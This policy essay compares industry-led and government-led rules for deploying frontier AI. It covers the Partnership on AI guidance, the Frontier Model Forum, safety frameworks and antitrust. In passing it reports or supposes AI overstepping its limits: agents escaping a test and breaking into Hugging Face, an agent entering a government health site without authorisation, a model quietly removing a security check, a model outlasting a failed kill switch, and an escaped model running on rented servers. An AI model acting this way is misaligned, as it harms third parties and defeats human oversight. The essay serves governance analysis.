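More knowledge does not always bring people closer to agreement. The sceptics and worried participants who spent eight weeks arguing in 2023 hardly changed their forecasts. A dialogue may have more success with narrower questions, such as whether a test works. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that people with deep disagreements can still agree on better measurement and on procedures for reducing their uncertainty. For example, many experts accept that we should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do without it, and they can accept this while disagreeing about how large that risk is.

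### Trading concessions

If a company asked A, B and C about each practice separately, it would conclude that they agree only on external testing and incident reporting. If they met, A could accept the biological safeguards and the halt rule in return for the bias audit, and B and C could make similar concessions. Each would gain from the package of these three practices, although each would reject at least one of them on its own.

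The trade also illustrates perhaps the best argument for convening everyone, which is that the people present can write a text that suits them all and still omit the protection that matters most to someone absent. If A were absent, B and C would leave out the bias audit, since both are better off without it. If C were absent, A and B would drop the halt rule.

Such trades require people to say what they would give up, which is hard to do in public or on behalf of an employer. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers of international meetings, drawing on research about track II diplomacy, in which people meet unofficially and can explore ideas without committing their governments. Informality makes it easier to suggest a concession, but someone with authority still has to agree to it afterwards.

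Even after everyone has signed, the package is fragile. A gives up 31 points and gains 32.6, so it would lose from the deal if the halt rule took 17 points from it instead of 15, or if the bias audit removed only 25% of the loss from discrimination. A also has a strong motive to cheat, because with the bias audit in place it would gain 17.4 points by getting out of the other two practices. B would like to drop the bias audit and the halt rule, and C would like to drop the bias audit. If any of them succeeds, the others lose part of what they were promised and have less reason to keep their own commitments.

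New evidence can similarly undermine a bargain, even if everyone is honest. Suppose reassuring research leads C to halve the estimate of expected harm from loss of control. The package is then worth 29 to C, less than it costs. Support for external testing is much more robust, and C would still favor it after the same change of mind. Stix and Maas describe this brittleness, but it affects bargains more than practices that everyone wants anyway.

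Early success can also make a bargain harder to reach. If external testing and incident reporting are already in force and their effects overlap, together they have removed 28% of every loss. The package then has less harm left to prevent, and its value falls to about 23.5 for A and just under 31 for C, so both would now refuse it.

Even if the three people keep all five practices, they have not agreed on priorities. With a budget for only one of the three disputed practices, A would keep the bias audit, B the biological safeguards and C the halt rule. All three support external testing, but testers have limited time, so they could also disagree about what to test first. A would have testers start with unfair decisions, B with help with pathogens and C with resistance to being shut down. The Partnership's guidance does not rank the risks it covers, which probably made the text easier to support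 but leaves this choice to whoever runs the tests.

### Legitimacy

People sometimes accept a decision they dislike because they had a fair chance to influence it, but the people who bear the risks of a model usually have no say in its release. In *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee*, the Partnership on AI argued that good AI safety policy needs input from everyone with a stake in AI's future, not just technology companies and lawmakers. Sunstein writes that agreeing on particulars lets people show each other respect, since nobody has to win the argument about principles.

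However, *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) notes scholars' criticism of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people without giving them any real power. An effort to convene "everyone" may also leave some groups out. The Partnership's October 2023 press release named 11 institutions whose people it had consulted, of which seven were AI or technology companies and four were research or policy organisations. None was a trade union or a consumer group, although the list was incomplete, the ACLU sat on the steering committee, and the Partnership's board had consulted experts on labour and civil rights that July.

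The Partnership still chooses its committees for their variety. The first members of its European steering committee include people from Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute and Mastercard. A varied membership makes it more likely that somebody will raise a neglected harm. To judge whether such a process deserves trust, we would also need to know which practices the final text includes at the request of people who do not build models, and which of their requests the companies refused.

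## What the Partnership on AI's guidance asks of developers

The Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment is the fullest example of a deployment protocol written by a broad group of institutions. More than 40 institutions helped write the October 2023 draft, which the Partnership on AI expanded in 2024. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the term covers frontier models and many less capable ones. The document has 22 guidelines, most of which list baseline practices (a suggested minimum) and recommended practices for developers willing to do more.

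The working group included staff from Anthropic, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Partnership lists supporters of the guidance but no companies that have promised to follow it, and warns that the text "should not be read as representing views from the individual contributors or organizations". The guidance is therefore a detailed proposal for a shared protocol, which each company can adopt, change or ignore.

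### The 22 guidelines

The Partnership on AI sorts the guidelines into three stages of a model's life, plus a group on societal impact that applies throughout.

| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Look for new kinds of risk; develop the model in small, tested steps; protect it from theft and tampering; write a pre-systems card; set up internal bodies to manage risk |
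| Before deployment | Test the model internally; let outsiders evaluate it; have people attack it and share the findings; publish its main ingredients and likely effects; document it for customers who build on it; restrict unsafe uses |
| After deployment | Monitor use; report incidents; plan for withdrawal; help to develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact | Support outside inspection of models and training data; treat data workers fairly; assess effects on human rights; collect feedback; measure environmental effects; label synthetic content; disclose severe risks to the labour market |

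The pre-systems card is the most unusual item. Before research on Heron began, its developer would write down who will build the model, how they will choose the training data and which safety tests they will run. Describing the tests in advance makes it harder for a company to drop one that goes badly. The Partnership also recommends that independent experts review the card and that the developer write a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop.

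However, these last two steps are only recommendations. Under the baseline practices, the developer submits the card to regulators "where required" and updates it as needed. Where no law requires a card, Heron's developer could meet the minimum without showing the card to anyone outside the company.

The guidance has stricter external evaluation requirements for frontier models than for others. It asks developers of less capable chatbots to give outside researchers controlled access and consult independent auditors. It asks frontier developers to also provide enough access, computing power and time for a proper evaluation before launch. The guideline sets no minimum, so a company could give Heron's evaluators a week and claim to have followed it. In the November 2024 edition of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the checklist for frontier models offered as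 a service still describes reliable third-party auditing as an open challenge.

The Partnership wants red-teaming throughout development. Frontier developers should bring in outside experts and people whom the model will affect, choose outsiders who have an incentive to find real flaws, and share the findings. A trick that gets past Heron's refusals may also work on a competitor's model, so sharing it helps both the competitor and attackers. The guidance therefore calls for responsible disclosure, and lets a developer leave evaluation results out of its public reports if publishing them would be dangerous enough, which in practice is the developer's decision.

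After launch, Heron's developer would need to give outsiders and its own staff a secure way to report safety problems, and to notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". The guideline does not define a critical incident or set a deadline, and according to a note, baseline practices are still emerging. If two companies had the same near miss, one could report it the next day, the other could never report it, and both could claim to have complied.

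The guideline on decommissioning distinguishes three ways to withdraw a model: restricting it to fewer uses, suspending it until the problem is fixed, and retiring it permanently. If customers were using Heron to look for flaws in hospital software, the developer might first bar it from security work, then suspend it if that failed. The developer writes its own criteria for these steps. Setting them beforehand is useful because staff who discover a problem do not have to invent a policy on the spot.

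Unlike most of the other guidelines, the one on labour-market disclosure covers harm that a model can do by working well. If Heron can do most of an insurance clerk's job, many clerks could lose their work even though the model has no fault to report. The guidance asks the developer to consult experts and affected communities, decide how large a risk counts as severe, assess the model, and share its findings and methods. Because the developer sets the threshold, it can set it so high that it never has to disclose anything.

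The guideline on data workers, the people who label training examples or review a model's answers, is probably the easiest to check. Under it, developers should pay these workers above the local living wage, or hire contractors who do. A journalist with a few payslips could check whether a company does this, while none of the guidelines on dangerous abilities has such a clear test.

### Which guidelines apply to which model

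Which of the 22 guidelines apply to a model depends on its type and how it is released. On the Partnership on AI's website, a developer chooses one of three model types and one of four release types, and gets a list of the guidelines for that combination. The lowest model type covers specialised tools such as music generators. The two higher types are advanced models, which include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models, and frontier models, which go well beyond the current state of the art. The table gives the number of guidelines on the website for these two types.

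| Model type | Kept internal | Research release | Controlled service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | No list, only advice to wait |

The numbers follow the Partnership's principle that guidance should grow with a model's abilities and with the number of people who can reach it. An open frontier model would rank highest on both, but the Partnership gives a short warning instead of a long list. It says developers should use staged rollouts and restricted access until they are confident they can manage the risks. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief, summarised this as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. That is slightly too strong, because the Partnership says open access may become viable once developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards, though it doesn't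 say who should judge whether they have.

So the Partnership's advice depends heavily on whether a model counts as advanced or frontier. If Heron is advanced, its developer can publish the weights after following 19 guidelines, which are the same as those for a frontier service except that they leave out responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and labour-market disclosure. If Heron is a frontier model, the Partnership advises its developer not to publish the weights yet. Developers classify their own models, and the Partnership's website advises them to choose the higher type when they are unsure. The test on the website is whether any one of four signs applies, such as the use of far more computing power than is usual. The November 2024 checklist is looser, stating only that a model that meets "at least some" of the signs *could* be considered frontier.

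### What public comment changed

The Partnership on AI took comments on the draft until 15 January 2024. Many concerned the draft's coverage of only the companies that train and release models, a gap the Partnership admitted in *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (2024). The gap was most serious for open models, which many other parties also handle. According to the same post, 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 33.3% of those released in 2021.

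On 11 April 2024, the Partnership and the software-hosting company GitHub held a workshop with 50 experts. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang published the results in a report that July. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) described the report as guidance for everyone who builds, hosts, adapts or serves AI based on open models.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) divides the work of reducing risk among the organisations that handle a model between its training and its use. To combat sexual images made without the subject's consent, for example, the original developer can screen the training data, and both it and an adapter (somebody who fine-tunes the model for a particular purpose) can add filters. A hosting site can remove versions built to produce such images, an app's developer can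 detect the images and let users report them, and social media companies can limit their spread. However, each may assume that someone else has dealt with the problem, and Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that responsibility does get lost in this way.

The workshop produced 15 measures to prevent, detect and respond to misuse. The checklist for open models in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists who is mainly responsible for each. The revision brought in new participants but left most of the work with the original developers, who have a main role in 12 of the measures. App developers have a main role in six and hosting services in five. Adapters have a main role in only one, although they can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

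The checklists for a frontier service and an open advanced model differ mainly in what the developer can still control after release.

| | Frontier model offered as a service | Advanced model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast abilities and write a pre-systems card | Filter harmful material out of the training data |
| Testing | Evaluate and red-team the model, internally and with outsiders | Do the same, and fine-tune the model to see how badly it can behave |
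| Limits on use | Identity checks, usage limits and filters | A licence and built-in safeguards; adapters and app developers add their own |
| Monitoring | Watch how customers use the service | Read public forums and reports; hosting services and apps monitor their own users |
| Withdrawal | Restrict, suspend or retire the model | Stop hosting it or change the licence; existing copies remain |

Srikumar and colleagues are more candid about the weak points of the open checklist. They note that a licence forbidding harmful uses is hard to enforce and conflicts with open-source norms, so it may drive users to a less careful developer's model. They also suggest that hosting sites could review a model's documentation before anyone uploads the model, but warn that this might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. The warning may be right, but it also serves the interests of GitHub, which co-hosted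 the workshop and would have to do the reviewing.

Two other changes have had less attention. The 15 measures for open models leave out fair pay for data workers, human rights assessments and environmental reporting. The website still includes all three in its 19 guidelines for the same kind of model, so a developer can choose the official list with fewer social duties. The wording is also weaker. The website lists letting outsiders test an advanced open model as a baseline practice, whereas the checklist says that developers "can" do it.

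The revision didn't settle the argument about openness, and both supporters and sceptics of open models can quote the Partnership in their favour. In *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), submitted to a US government consultation, the Partnership argued that open and closed models both carry risks and that precautions should fit the evidence. The November checklist repeats the earlier advice to restrict frontier models at first.

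### Classifying risks without ranking them

To deal with disagreement about which harms matter most, the October 2023 draft classifies risks in two ways. It places them on a range from known risks, which are reasonably well understood, to speculative ones, which people have not repeatedly observed or thoroughly studied. It also separates risks in the model itself, such as bias in its training data, from risks that arise when somebody builds a product with it. The Partnership on AI classified 16 risks this way, including hallucination (confident false answers), hate speech, surveillance, job losses, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

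Neither line measures how bad a risk is. Two people can agree that a danger is speculative even if one considers it the most urgent risk and the other a distraction. They can also agree that developers should look for early signs of it through experiments and red-teaming. The second line helps show who can act on a risk, because a developer can retrain its own model but has much less control over a customer's product. For product risks, the developer mostly provides documentation and ways of labelling AI-generated content.

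The map still influences priorities. A busy manager may take "speculative" to mean "can wait", even though the term describes the evidence for a harm and not its size. The map also does not name loss of control over AI. The Partnership notes that the illustration is incomplete, and developers should look for new risks and "dangerous capabilities" in general. But someone who fears loss of control most, like C in the earlier example, would have to argue for it under a general heading, whereas the map names discrimination explicitly.

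### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance contains no numerical threshold for a dangerous ability. It tells companies to write rules on when they should not release a model, but does not say what those rules should be. No one is responsible for checking whether companies follow the guidance, and there are no consequences for companies that do not. The Partnership planned to convene a group to study how companies applied it, with yearly case examples or public reporting. In August 2026, the Partnership's page for this work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, listed six posts, the newest dated 26 November 2024, and none of their titles announced a yearly review.

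Lack of knowledge probably explains some of these gaps. In July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that thresholds that might weigh against open release were "not yet articulated", and that governments and companies had just made shared thresholds a priority at the Seoul summit. The Partnership could have set a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model, as the EU's AI Act does, but it thought judging risk by a model's size or generality alone was an oversimplification. It also presented the 2024 edition as material for regulators, including the drafters of the EU code, who were in a better position to impose numbers.

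Disagreement probably also helps explain why the guidance sets no threshold for stopping. Setting one requires people to decide how much danger is acceptable, and by classifying risks instead, they could put off that decision. A stop rule is also expensive for the participating companies. And the Partnership can't force companies to remain members, so threatening penalties might drive away the developers whose behaviour it most wants to change.

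These explanations are inferences, because the published texts don't record which proposals the group rejected or who opposed them. But ignorance about AI can't explain everything. Even without better science, the group could have written in 2023 that a company should report a serious incident within three days and publish a yearly list of the guidelines it has not followed. Companies would have disliked both rules.

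The guidance is vague but still has some value. For example, it includes "Commission external red teaming by independent experts", and an outsider can find out whether a company has done this. But the guidance mostly doesn't specify how much companies should do, how soon or how well. A company can therefore do nearly everything on the list superficially and still claim to follow it.

### Internal models and agents in 2026

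The guidelines for internal models are the most outdated, because they don't describe a model that writes the code for its own successor. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), the Partnership on AI correctly expected internal deployment to become more common. But it was thinking of systems like those that choose posts for a social media feed, where a company builds a model into its product and never lets anyone use the model directly.

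Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives a checklist of only eight guidelines for internal frontier models. They include internal tests, security and red-teaming, and the baseline practices call for some red-teaming by outsiders. The checklist omits external evaluation, monitoring, incident reporting and decommissioning. If Heron quietly removed a security check while working on its developer's training code, nothing on the checklist would have required staff to monitor its work or report what happened. An internal model has few users but may have access to the company's most valuable systems, so its number of users is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

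It is also unclear whether an internal model needs a pre-systems card. On the Partnership on AI's website, the entry on security for internal models contains the text about the card, apparently by mistake. The later checklist has the correct security text and doesn't mention the card. A card would be especially useful for an internal model because outsiders may never see the model, and the plan described in the card might be their only chance to ask questions. Labour-market disclosure is also missing from the guidance for internal models, so that guideline would not cover a company that replaced half its own staff with one.

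The Partnership treats the ability to carry out commands in the outside world as one sign of a frontier model. Companies now sell agents with this ability as ordinary products, so the sign covers far more than the few exceptional models that the category was meant for. A developer that took the sign literally would have to follow all 22 guidelines for a modest booking assistant, and would be advised not to publish the weights. Most developers would probably ignore the sign instead, which would weaken the rest of the definition.

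Some of the guidelines fit AI agents well. The guidance on monitoring frontier services covers risks from combining a model with other models, which matters when several agents work together. Restricting, suspending or retiring a model is a sensible response to a misbehaving agent, although the person in charge may need to stop the agent within seconds. The Partnership named agents as its next subject in November 2024, but the 22 guidelines do not cover which permissions an agent should have, what records it should leave or when a human must approve its actions.

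The guidance also treats testing as a way to reduce risk, and does not consider that a test may itself be dangerous. It asks frontier developers to guard against unauthorised access to the model and leaks of information about it during external evaluations. These precautions don't address harm the model may do to outsiders, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. A guideline written after that incident would require developers to contain a model before testing it for dangerous abilities, and to warn anyone it reaches if the containment fails.

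## The case for letting developers write the rules

In mid-2026, the Partnership on AI's 22 guidelines contained little advice on securing an AI agent. But *Publications*, the reading list of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, includes a brief on that subject, dated 3 June. People who want developers to write deployment rules expect that developers' guidance will often cover new problems before other guidance does, because the companies that build the models run into those problems first.

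Suppose Heron's engineers find that a certain wording makes the model write working attack code. They know how often the trick succeeds, which filter missed it and how much a fix would slow the service. They can also quietly warn a few competitors. A meeting of 40 institutions could not safely discuss the trick in detail, since one leak would expose it to attackers. Once the engineers have a working fix, the companies could make it common practice within weeks.

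The history of frontier safety frameworks gives some support to the claim about speed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. California did not pass its law on such frameworks until 2025.

Developers also have a reason to want common rules. Heron's developer would lose customers if it delayed the launch by two months to finish its tests and its competitors did not wait, but no company would lose much if they all delayed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that without collaboration, competition could lead companies to neglect safety, intentionally or not, and that working together gives each company a stake in the others' standards.

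All this is a good reason to think developers *could* write effective rules, but a weaker reason to think they would choose rules that cost them money. Their knowledge is also uneven, since an engineer who understands Heron's filters may know nothing about how employers use Heron to sort job applications.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders opened membership to companies that build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe and are willing to take part in joint projects. Felstead lists the same six members in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI, the Canadian company Cohere and all Chinese developers were still outside the Forum.

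The Forum has a fund for independent safety research and has published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. These publications deal mainly with biological weapons, cyberattacks, the security of models and agents, and how to test models and write safety frameworks. None of their titles mentions discrimination, privacy or jobs, so A, who feared discrimination most in the earlier example, would find little about it in them.

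In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it worked. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in May. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because companies will not tell each other about a serious weakness if the press may find out. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a member has kept an embarrassing discovery to itself.

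The Frontier Model Forum has published its newest common method, a way to rate jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a framework that combines scores for how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

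One jailbreak might take an expert a day of trial and error and only get Heron to explain a flaw that any textbook covers. Another might be a single sentence that anybody can paste in to make Heron plan and carry out whole attacks. Heron's developer should clearly deal with the second one first. But without a common method for rating jailbreaks, two companies may rate the same one differently and spend their time on less dangerous ones.

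Nobody yet knows how well the ratings work. The Forum still plans to test whether different assessors reach similar scores and whether the scores reflect real differences in risk. It invited comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them in consultation with its members, but commenters do not share in the drafting. The announcement sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak with a high score.

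### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework consists mostly of if-then rules that tie safeguards to test results. METR compared the policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025 and looked for nine common elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for stronger protection | 9 |
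| Security of the weights | How it will stop people stealing the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop people misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a model because the safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop work on the model itself | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will bring out everything the model can do | 7 |
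| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All 12 companies' policies include accountability and updates, which leave the companies plenty of discretion. Fewer commit to halting development or to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, either of which can prevent a launch. The similarity between the policies is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because METR had proposed the basic design and each company could read the policies published before its own.

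The thresholds differ more than their names suggest. Suppose Heron helps a biology graduate make a known pathogen, but several models already on sale give the same help. OpenAI's policy compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so Heron could still count as dangerous. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, which has a similar effect. Meta asks how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a company using that test might find it easier to argue that Heron adds nothing new.

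The companies also differ in which dangers their policies include. Eleven of the 12 policies cover biological or chemical weapons, but only Cohere's and NVIDIA's mention unlawful discrimination.

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, replacing the one METR compared. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. So at least one of the eight promises to halt development is now weaker than METR's count suggests. Supporters of common rules can cite this change as evidence, since a company that promises to stop alone has a strong reason to withdraw the promise when others keep going.

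Governments have begun to give these documents legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, but lets them choose their own thresholds. Companies that sign the EU code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

### Evaluators, limits and a new authority

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the first signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists three parts to his plan. Outside evaluators would have permanent access to check safety measures, the labs would coordinate on common safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian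 governments would coordinate with each other.

Anthropic committed to the first part, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did the same that day, promising "independent evaluators with employee-like access" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Such an embedded evaluator might see Heron during training and ask the engineers about a failed test, while an ordinary external evaluator might get a week with the finished model. Musk suggested instead that competing labs test one another's models before release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought labs already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

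OpenAI later announced an arrangement that *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, describes as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Altman's original pledge did not specify who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them or whether they could publish criticism OpenAI disliked. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish criticism might still improve its decisions, but would give outsiders little reason to trust those decisions.

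Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the companies to limit development itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes his warning in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted labs to slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared safety requirements backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations, so even his proposal would not leave everything to the labs.

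On 22 November, Pachocki suggested what such a limit might measure. Developers would agree not to go past a certain level of perplexity, along with other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

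Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If Heron gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If it gives each one a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum score. If the companies agreed on a minimum of 5, a developer could release a model that scored 5.2 but would have to stop a training run before the score fell below 5.

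A number like this has clear advantages over a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities". A developer can calculate it before anyone uses the model, and it covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But to make their scores comparable, the companies would need to use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A company can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason, without changing the underlying model's perplexity. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those gains.

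The limit would also give a developer near the floor a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is, whereas companies normally want high benchmark scores. Someone outside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, would therefore have to run the test or watch it being run.

Pachocki has not proposed a first limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave no number or date, and The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wants an industry standard to set the limit and the milestones for passing it. Altman endorsed the idea and called for shared norms for evaluating models and attacking their safety cases. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman presented the discussion as a way to carry out the White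 House Accord of September.

A standing body could settle such details. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' plan on 15 September. The plan grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

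Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is generous, because US law makes brokers join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. They have not said what powers the authority would have over a company that broke its rules.

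The authority does not seem to have launched yet, although one news aggregator says it has. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, reported in late September that the companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Other developers may not accept rules written by the leading labs. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. If large companies write testing rules that only large companies can afford to follow, the rules may both improve safety and protect the companies' market share, and it will be hard to tell which the companies intended.

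### Antitrust

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but each company may slow down for its own reasons. Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their customers' subscriptions. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

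Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. ETV Bharat reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior staff at several labs, who wrote that competition was too strong for any one company to slow down alone. But the staff also asked governments to support a global slowdown, and the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation or antitrust exemptions. The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to show that several executives praising the same essay amounts to an agreement.

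Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to mediate the labs' discussions, or at least to allow them through a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

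Altman's answer is convincing for only some of the proposals. OpenAI can admit embedded evaluators whatever Anthropic does, and companies that rate jailbreaks by a common method remain free to compete. Felstead's list of antitrust concerns includes sharing commercially sensitive information, so companies that exchange warnings should leave out prices and launch dates. The list also includes restrictions on output, and a common limit on development comes much closer to being one. Pachocki's limit would do little for safety if each company could exceed it at will, but making it binding also makes it legally risky.

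Felstead points out that even if the companies would win in court, the possibility of a case may deter lawyers from approving useful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. From 2000 until that year, the federal agencies had a joint position that recognised some benefits of cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research. Either would protect safety discussions without letting the companies decide which agreements are in the public interest.

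### When prevention fails

Suppose a copy of Heron escapes onto servers rented from a cloud company. It cannot improve itself, but it keeps running. The developer's safety framework covers when to restrict the developer's own copies. It probably does not cover who should ask the cloud company to cut off the servers, whether competitors should suspend similar models, or who should warn the hospitals whose software Heron can attack.

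Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that existing frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect this kind of joint response. Companies set triggers for their own actions but have little idea what others will do, so they would have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis. The closest Mengesha found to a coordinated rule was Anthropic's provision that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them, which takes account of other developers' actions only by relaxing protection.

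Mengesha thinks incentives explain the gap. A company that keeps staff and computing power in reserve for emergencies pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also help a company bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha compares the problem to experiments in which groups of players must pay to stay below a dangerous climate threshold. When the players do not know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. The players are not rival companies, so the experiments are only suggestive, but AI developers also disagree about where the danger begins and cannot see one another's plans.

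Events in 2026 make the objection harder to dismiss. Fladgate reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the public learned of it from the prime minister on 23 September. These dates do not show when OpenAI noticed or when it told Australia, but three months is a long time for other governments not to know they should check their own sites. On 20 September, an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

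Developers can reply that they have begun to close the gap. The Forum has its information-sharing agreement and brief on incident response, and the planned authority would set standards for reporting incidents. The Forum's members also include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the world's cloud computing and could agree among themselves how to shut down an escaped model. This is a fair reply for incidents that technology companies can handle on their own. But reporting an incident does not settle who should act next, and hospitals, power companies and governments are not members of the Forum.

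Mengesha would bring those groups in through a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would trigger that response. The authority could look for gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to warn hospitals. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it did nothing when its trigger occurred.

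The full registry needs a government, but the Forum's members could exchange their plans now without one. Mengesha thinks that openness about plans may improve coordination substantially even without any legal duty, but expects companies to resist, because a trigger they have written down and shown to others leaves their managers less freedom to decide under pressure.

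## The case for rules set by governments

People who want governments to lead think frontier AI needs rules that bind every developer. Cohere could lawfully ignore testing rules that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed on, but not a statute. Supporters of government rules also think voters should be able to remove whoever chooses between contested risks.

In a voluntary process, A, B and C, who most feared discrimination, biological misuse and loss of control respectively, could each refuse any practice whose burdens seemed to outweigh its benefits. A legislature could impose the bias audit even if B and C objected, perhaps because the people the audit would protect can vote. B and C would have to comply, although they could campaign to change the law. Companies, campaigners and scientists would still advise the legislators, but none of them would have a veto.

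A regulator could also deal with cheating. Once all three had accepted the package of disputed practices, A could gain 17.4 points by secretly dropping the biological safeguards and the halt rule. A fine F removes the temptation if

p × F > 17.4

where p is the chance that the regulator finds out. If p is one half, the fine has to be worth about 35 points, and if p is one in ten, it has to be worth more than 174. So a regulator with few inspectors needs enormous fines, or some way of making companies show it what they are doing.

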